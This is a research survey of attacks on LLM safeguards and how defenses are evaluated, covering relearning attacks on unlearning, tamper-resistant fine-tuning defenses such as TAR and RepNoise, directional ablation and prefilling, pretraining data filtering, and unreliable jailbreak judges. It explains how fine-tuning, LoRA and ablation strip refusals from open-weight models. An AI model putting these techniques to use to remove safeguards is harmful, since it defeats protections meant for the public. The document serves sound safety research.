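In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used principal components to explain why relearning works so well, and then to resist it. They measured how unlearning moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along each component, and how much of that movement a relearning attack reversed. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant components. The attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes to minor components.

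They explain the pattern with a simplified model of training in which small changes to the weights have proportional effects. In that model, the share of the change along component *k* that an attacker reverses in *T* training steps is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance of the activations along the component and *c* is a constant. Suppose *cT* is 1. The attacker then reverses 98% of the change along a component with variance 4, but only about 10% along one with variance 0.1.

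By itself, the formula implies only a delay, since ten times as many steps would reverse 63% of the change along the minor component. Xiao and colleagues also argue that extra training should not help that much. Dominant components carry features that many texts share, so training on related texts pushes each of these components in a consistent direction. Minor components carry details of single texts, so the pushes from different texts largely cancel out.

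Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), makes an existing unlearning method work on the minor components. Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts from the activations their average direction and their largest principal components:

$$h' = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (v_k \cdot h)\, v_k$$

Here *v*₀ is the average direction and the other *vₖ* are the largest components. The defender applies the same subtraction as in directional ablation, but to several directions at once. The loss then mostly affects what remains.

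Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with several other techniques and attacked the resulting models with Deeb and Roger's test. One, MLP Breaking, turns the output of certain layers away from its original direction, much as circuit breakers do. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) filters the dominant components out of each weight update. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) looks for weights that keep their effect after small changes. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after the relearning attack.

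| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
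| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With CIR and MCU together, accuracy after the attack was only slightly above guessing on all three sets. The model also kept nearly all of its general ability, scoring 63.8% to 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model. The results again confirm that RMU alone, by contrast, mostly hides knowledge.

Most of the improvement came from CIR, which an earlier team had designed. Without CIR, MCU made little difference to the two WMDP results. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by a further 3 to 9 points. On cybersecurity, adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU, with accuracy after the attack of 28.5% against 31.6%. Xiao and colleagues leave the combination of CIR and SAM out of their main table and describe SAM's benefits as limited.

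There is good evidence that MCU's choice of components matters. Subtracting the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6% accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack, about the same as without MCU. The benefit also appeared in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

The WMDP sets in these experiments were small, with 203 questions on cybersecurity and 144 on biology. Only a fifth of each set, about 41 and 29 questions, was used for testing. Xiao and colleagues averaged the probability the model gave to the right answer, which fluctuates less than a count of correct answers. But with so few questions, a three-point difference between methods may not mean much.

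All the results for MCU in the table come from its designers, who also ran one adaptive attack. They assumed an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. Accuracy reached 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They call this attacker strictly stronger than the one in the standard test, but the standard attack had reached a higher accuracy on cybersecurity, 31.6%. As with thermometer encoding, this suggests that the adaptive attack could be improved. Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against jailbreaks or quantization.

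## Can safeguards survive an attacker who can retrain the model?

Relearning attacks can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to delete, and a few steps of fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training. Some researchers have therefore designed safeguards to withstand further training. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives changes to the model's weights.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can't monitor what people do with them or update the safeguard. An attacker can choose the training data, the training method and how long to train, and can start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails.

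No safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could train a new model from nothing. Designers therefore claim resistance only up to a certain amount of retraining, usually counted in training steps. Each step updates the weights once, using a small batch of examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare such claims to the ratings for burglar-proof safes. One standard rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

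### RepNoise: pushing harmful activations toward noise

RepNoise tries to remove the information inside a model that would help it relearn harmful behavior. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The middle term measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. The last term has a minus sign, so training makes harmful answers less likely. α and β set the balance among the terms. RepNoise pushes the activations of every layer toward noise, whereas RMU pushes those of one layer toward a single point.

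Rosati and colleagues then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With all 10,000 examples, the unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to at least 0.72, while the RepNoise model's score never exceeded 0.13. A version trained without the noise term scored at least 0.70, so the noise seemed to provide the protection. They tested three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and acknowledged that higher rates could still defeat the method.

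### TAR: training against simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies the idea of adversarial training to weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B and first applied an unlearning method similar to RMU. They then simulated attacks by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on hazardous text, measured how much knowledge had come back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. They made 750 such adjustments. The objective is

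$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

θ is the model's weights before the attack, and attack(θ) is its weights after the attack. *L*_TR is small if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and *L*_retain is small if the unattacked model keeps its other abilities. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

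It takes too much computation to work out exactly how changing the original weights would affect the result of 64 training steps, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose the model has a single weight of 5, and the simulated attack moves it to 3. If a weight slightly above 3 would lower *L*_TR, TAR raises the original weight slightly above 5. Attackers use the same straight-through shortcut in BPDA.

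The choice of *L*_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible, the model learned to make it shoot up in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. A loss that rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words worked better. By the end of training, the model trained with this loss stopped the simulated attacker at all 64 steps.

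According to Qi and colleagues, the original TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, much more than 64, based on tests with 28 different attacks.

### How small changes defeated both

Qi and colleagues attacked the models that the designers had released, at first changing almost nothing about the designers' own tests. The code for testing RepNoise always gave the attacker's examples in the same order, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

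Qi and colleagues got similar results for TAR. The original paper reported that two attacks recovered nothing and a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result, so the best run is a better measure of security than the average.

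Qi and colleagues then replaced the designers' training programs with a widely used standard one, and the attacks on both defenses became more reliable. They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the gradients in the first few steps were so large that they seemed to move the weights much too far and damage the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid a very similar problem. When Qi and colleagues kept the early steps small, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. They suspect that TAR depended on this instability, which would make it closely related to obfuscated gradients.

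Both defenses left in the model the harmful information they were supposed to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and training the TAR model on its own retain set largely restored its score on the hazardous questions, even though neither set of examples contained that information.

Test results could be misleading even before any attack. The first released TAR model scored near the guessing rate on WMDP in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues' second version no longer had this problem, but had become overcautious about harmless biology questions.

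The original paper's headline figure was an average over all 28 attacks, and 20 of these were variations of the same method on the same data. Only two used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, although the paper's results showed that LoRA largely defeated TAR. An average can hide such a failure. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, and the two LoRA attacks raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, even though an attacker who picks LoRA gets 65%.

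### TAR's revised claim

Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. They now cite the criticism and claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. Most of the paper's 26 attacks run for 500 steps, and they repeat each attack with different random seeds. The table shows accuracy on WMDP.

| Subject | No defense | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | RMU after attacks (average) |
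|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR did much better than RMU in these tests, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average. The test results are still averages over attacks and seeds, so they don't show how well the most successful attacker did. The revised paper acknowledges that TAR's protection varies when attackers use LoRA or learning rates unlike those used in TAR's training.

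TAR was less effective at preserving a model's refusal of harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Qi and colleagues mostly changed how the attacker trained. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested a simpler option, which is to run the same attack for longer. They first compared the training objectives of fifteen defenses and found that these followed four templates:

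| Template | What the defender prepares for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stable region | Small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | The harmful activations present at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Harmful training that also damages ordinary abilities | SEAM, SDD |

The stable-region defenses have the same form as adversarial training for images, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights or activations instead of the image. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates are designed for a limited attacker, and that nothing keeps a real attacker within those limits once the weights are public.

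They tested six of the defenses on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The attack trained each model for 3,375 steps, making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They ran it at three learning rates for each pairing of defense and model, for 72 runs in all. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so comparing defended models with unprotected ones is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness also rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model.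 Many of these defenses therefore gave little protection even before the attacker trained for longer.

VAA was the one clear exception. It kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout, at all three learning rates. But it also made the model much less capable, reducing its accuracy on general test questions from 66.4% to 42.5%.

In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but also less capable. With VAA on Qwen3 8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy on the general questions fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker would have little use for such a model. CTRAP is designed to make a model collapse under harmful training, but on Zephyr harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. Vaccine failed in both respects on Llama 2, where the attack raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and accuracy from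 45.1% to 53.7%.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting and always used the same 9,000 examples. They did not test RepNoise, TAR, or any other defense based on removing information. They also can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr against an even longer attack.

Designers are still trying to slow the attacker down. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, propose a defense called BECON that makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights. A training step that moves the weights a small distance ρ lowers this loss by about

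$$\rho\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)\rVert$$

so a very small gradient means that the attacker gains very little from each step. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON resists attacks with varied training settings. However, their mathematical guarantee assumes plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, and the loss of a real language model has a much more complicated shape. Attackers also commonly use training methods that rescale small gradients, and a long enough attack may carry the weights out of the flat region.

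### TamperBench

Designers often test their defenses with different attacks and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one changed its internal representations without training. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, by more than a tenth.

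Without the limit on lost ability, the search made Qwen3 8B look very harmful, but the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after the worst attack. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own use may weaken them by accident.

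TAR reduced the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, more than the other added defenses did. But before any attack, the TAR model answered about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. About eight points of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. With tuned settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, all the versions they tested reached at least 0.82. Such defenses may therefore help against accidental damage or a half-hearted attacker, even if they can't stop a determined one.

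These tests measured whether models refused harmful requests and didn't check whether they had hazardous knowledge. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, although two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to attack.

### Attacks that need no retraining

An attacker may not have to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests the fine-tuning defenses TAR and SEAM against directional ablation and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

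SEAM is meant to make harmful training backfire. During safety training, it pushes the gradients for harmful and ordinary text in opposite directions:

$$L_{\text{SEAM}} = \cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta),\ \nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)\big) + \dots$$

The remaining terms make harmful answers less likely and train refusals. Suppose the harmful loss has gradient (1, 0) and the ordinary loss has gradient (−1, 0). To lower the harmful loss, the attacker has to reduce the first weight, which raises the ordinary loss by the same amount. Ablation doesn't follow either gradient, so it doesn't set off the trap.

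On harmful questions from the BeaverTails data set, ablation raised the attack success rate against SEAM on Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 73%, compared with 85% after ablation on the same model without SEAM. Against TAR, the rate rose only from 5% to 26%. The size of TAR's advantage is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures for ablation against TAR on two other test sets (62% and 68% on one, 33% and 77% on the other). Prefilling alone added only a few percentage points on BeaverTails.

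These success rates assume an attacker who makes many attempts. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted an attack as successful if any version gave a harmful answer. An attacker who used only the ten most promising versions, chosen using separate questions, still achieved on average 85% of the success rate with all 96.

Kuo and colleagues also trained the defended models themselves, and their TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. The results therefore don't refute the original claims, which covered only fine-tuning, but they do show that a safeguard against fine-tuning leaves open other ways to change a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than retraining requires. Kuo and colleagues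 propose adding ablation to the safety training, which reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%.

### Filtering the data before training

All the defenses so far start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge or behavior. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed hazardous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn it. A relearning attack then has no knowledge to recover, so the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

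The filter works in two stages. First, a simple program keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which covers more than 90% of the data. A small classifier then reads the rest and separates hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the main training set.

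O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. So they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model did not see the options together.

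The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics but performed about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of papers related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. An attack on the models' activations had some success on the multiple-choice test but not on the other test. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

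This is a much better result than any safeguard added after training has achieved, and the mechanism gives good reason to expect it. But an attack of 10,000 training steps is small. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200.

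Good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents that other researchers had assembled for WMDP, a project that cost more than $200,000 in total. O'Brien's team expects truly dangerous material to be harder to collect, but doesn't know how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination of defenses they tried. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without the model's help, so this attacker may not gain much.

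Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology was also meant to strengthen them, but it gave no clear benefit. It often raised their scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

Filtering training data may work only for specific knowledge. Other researchers have filtered out toxic or other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request. A developer who wants a model to refuse such requests would still need another safeguard.

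The filtered models were also small, had no chat training, and were less capable than other open models of their size. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn the missing subject, or each training step might take the attacker more compute. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

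## When does a successful attack say little about a defense?

The attacks on TAR and SEAM that avoided fine-tuning revealed a gap in the protection but did not refute the designers' claims, a difference readers can easily miss. An attack paper, like a defense paper, can also mislead readers through a faulty method or measurement.

### Attacks outside the original claim

When researchers assume a stronger attacker than a defense's designers did, they are testing a claim the designers may never have made. Such a test can still be useful. The embedding attack on circuit breakers, for example, matters to a developer who plans to publish a model's weights.

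Ren and colleagues describe some unlearning methods that don't change the model's weights. The developer adds examples or instructions to each prompt so that the model answers as if it had forgotten something. Anyone with the weights can get the knowledge back by leaving out the added text. This would not refute the method, because its designers only meant to suppress the knowledge, but it would matter to a company with a legal duty to erase data.

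A defense can work under one threat model and fail under another. Some AI companies want to stop competitors from training a cheaper model on their model's answers, a practice called distillation (unrelated to the defensive distillation of 2015). One type of defense alters the answers slightly to make them worse training material. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), such a defense can remove most of the benefit of copying under one threat model, but a single-token prefix defeats it under another. The paper advises designers to choose a threat model that matches the interface they will offer, and to report results under several.

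### Attacks that supply the answer

In a soft-token attack, a form of embedding attack, the attacker adds a few embeddings, called soft tokens, to a question and adjusts them until the model produces a chosen text. Researchers had used the attack to extract text that a model had supposedly unlearned, and took their success as evidence that the model still held it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed that this conclusion does not follow. The attacker looks for the soft tokens *s* that maximize

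$$P(c \mid e(x),\, s)$$

where *e*(*x*) is the embedded question and *c* is the text the attacker wants. Since *c* is part of the calculation, the attacker must already know the answer, and the search can write it into *s*.

They tested this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Some models had never seen this material, some had trained on it, and some had trained on it and then unlearned it by one of seven methods. The table gives the average number of soft tokens the attack needed.

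| Model's history | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned (range for seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The attack "recovered" facts about the authors just as easily from a model that had never read about them. A researcher who attacked only the unlearned models would have concluded that all seven methods had failed.

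The attack even worked on random strings, which no model could have memorized. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. This is possible because a soft token has room for far more information than such a string contains. In these models, a soft token consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits in total. A string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains only about 983 bits.

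These results don't show that the unlearning methods work. The number of soft tokens varied so much from question to question that the test could have missed a small difference between models. Chen and colleagues also note that rewording the questions or training the model further defeats many of the methods. They object only to using soft tokens as evidence. A relearning attack avoids the problem if its training data contain no clues to the answers being tested.

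### Judges that miscount harmful answers

To compute an attack success rate for a language model, researchers have to decide which answers are harmful. They usually do this with another model, called a judge, and its mistakes affect the computed rate.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared judges with people. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five attack methods, including simply asking repeatedly, on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The StrongREJECT judge screened the answers, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The scale ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, reached that level. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

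The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many did little better. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

These figures apply to difficult cases, because the set included only answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmful and left out the far more numerous answers that it had not. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested one of the same four judges, HarmBench's own, on 596 answers that people had labeled, and the judge's ratings matched the human labels 90.1% of the time. HarmBench's developers had assembled that set to validate their judge, so it may be a favorable test. On the same answers, three small general-purpose chat models used as judges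 missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones. The choice of judge alone could therefore make the same attack look strong or weak.

A judge that is right about most answers can still fail badly when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attacker collects 100 harmless answers to one request. The chance that the judge flags at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

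and the attack then counts as a success. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest success rate was Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and may try 10,000 times. When they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest.

A judge's errors can also create a difference between two models that are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the success rate that researchers should expect to measure as

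$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack truly succeeds 50% of the time both with and without a defense. If the judge catches 76% of the undefended model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the defended model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the defense seems to have made the model less safe. Defenses that change how a model writes could cause this error. Circuit breakers, for example, can make a model produce garbled text.

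### Unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The comparison therefore could not show which attack was better.

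Simply repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, without a jailbreak and with a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The original study had reported 31% for a single attempt, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts, though it used a different judge.

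Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, so a model that answered them had not failed. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten were meant to violate rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

### Harmful answers that are wrong

The people who rated answers for Schwinn and colleagues looked for compliance, so they could count instructions as harmful even if following them would achieve nothing. Checking whether dangerous instructions work takes expertise and may itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and measured how much accuracy they had lost:

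$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

*A* is the share of correct answers, and refusals do not count toward the jailbroken model's score. The tax reached 92% in the worst case. One attack, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Fine-tuning the refusals away barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the model still had the ability and that the attack had disrupted it. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes.

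More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of science questions, and kept the best result from ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The strongest known attack on Anthropic's deployed safeguards reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

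Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion weights, and Zhu and colleagues tested only one family. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. A high success rate against a small, older model may overstate the danger, but the same rate against a leading model probably means that the attacker can use most of the model's abilities.

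### When a higher cost is real protection

Suppose a defense cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 1% per attempt. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed with or without the defense, so a paper that sets no limit on attempts would report a 100% success rate for both. But the defense raises the average number of attempts needed from 2 to 100. If each attempt costs one cent, the attacker pays a dollar instead of two cents and the defense is nearly worthless, but it may be worth a lot if the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful requests so often led to account suspensions.

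Nasr and colleagues set a much higher standard. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with a good cipher, but only if the computation is beyond current technology. A defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours does not qualify. Many companies and criminal groups could afford that much computation, and an attacker with a valuable target would have good reason to pay for it.

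Yet the same researchers recommend filters as a limited layer of protection. The two positions are consistent because they concern different attackers. Someone who pastes a known jailbreak into a chatbot out of curiosity will probably not rent a computing cluster if the jailbreak fails. A defense that stops such people reduces misuse, even if an expert can break it in a day. However, its success against casual users is not evidence that it will stop an expert.

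The cost of an attack also matters less when only one attacker has to pay it. Removing the refusal direction from a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5, but even if it cost $50,000, one person could pay and share the edited model with everyone. Raising the cost of an attack therefore protects open-weight models less than online services, where the provider can block a method once it becomes known, so the next attacker has to find another.

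If designers claim resistance to 500 steps of fine-tuning, an attack that takes 5,000 steps does not refute the claim. A paper that reports an attack is more informative if it gives the success rate at several levels of attacker effort. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the judge or the number of attempts was unclear.

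### What makes a break convincing

The most important control is running the same attack on the undefended model. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time without the defense and 50% of the time with it, the defense has helped considerably, even though it still fails half the time. Both models should face the same number of attempts. If the attackers claim to have recovered knowledge, they should also run the attack on a model that never had it.

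Attackers should first reproduce the designers' result and then try to break the defense within the original threat model. After that, they can add capabilities one at a time and report each result separately. Nasr and colleagues did this for MELON, which tries to catch prompt injections by running the agent a second time with a different request. They attacked it both with and without knowledge of the defense, so readers can see how much of its protection depended on secrecy.

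People should read the outputs counted as successes, or at least a random sample if there are thousands. Gao recommends publishing the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful answers it flags). Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should measure these separately for each model and attack, because an overall figure can hide errors that make two equally safe models look different.

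Released code lets other people find the mistakes that remain, as happened with the flawed attack on stochastic activation pruning.

A defense's designers can help attackers catch mistakes before publication, because they know which settings matter and can tell whether the attackers have rebuilt the defense correctly. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) acknowledges that the designers of AI-Guardian, a defense for image classifiers, released their code, discussed the defense with the researchers who were breaking it, and commented on early drafts. A break can be valid even if the designers dispute it, but other researchers can use the designers' objections to decide what to test next.

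## Has breaking defenses led to better ones?

By 2026, researchers had been breaking defenses for a decade, and some of the most prolific doubted that this work had achieved much. In *Position* (2026), subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argue that research on attacks and defenses went slowly for image classifiers and has become harder still for large language models (LLMs). Carlini and Tramèr had helped break about 30 image defenses between 2016 and 2020.

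### The pessimistic argument

The argument starts with small changes to pictures that make a classifier mislabel them. After ten years of work, researchers still have no classifier that reliably resists such changes, even though the problem looks easy because anyone can count the wrong labels. Many of their evaluations also still lack rigor.

Rando and colleagues then argue that the language-model versions of this problem are harder in three ways.

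The safety problems of language models are harder to define than those of image classifiers. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker may write anything. It isn't clear what counts as an attack, since a user who gets a model to repeat a harmful text they supplied has learned nothing new. For open-weight models, researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Nobody would allow this in a test of an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

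Worst-case attacks are harder to find for language models than for image classifiers, because gradients are a poor guide to changing words and attackers have no formula for harm to optimize. Designers therefore can't generate worst-case attacks to train against, as Mądry and colleagues did for images, and mostly train against attacks they already know.

Finally, they are harder to evaluate. If a defense filters answers with a model that resembles the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score and still fail wherever the judge fails. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

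Rando and colleagues looked at six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning, and found all three kinds of difficulty in five of them. They conclude that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

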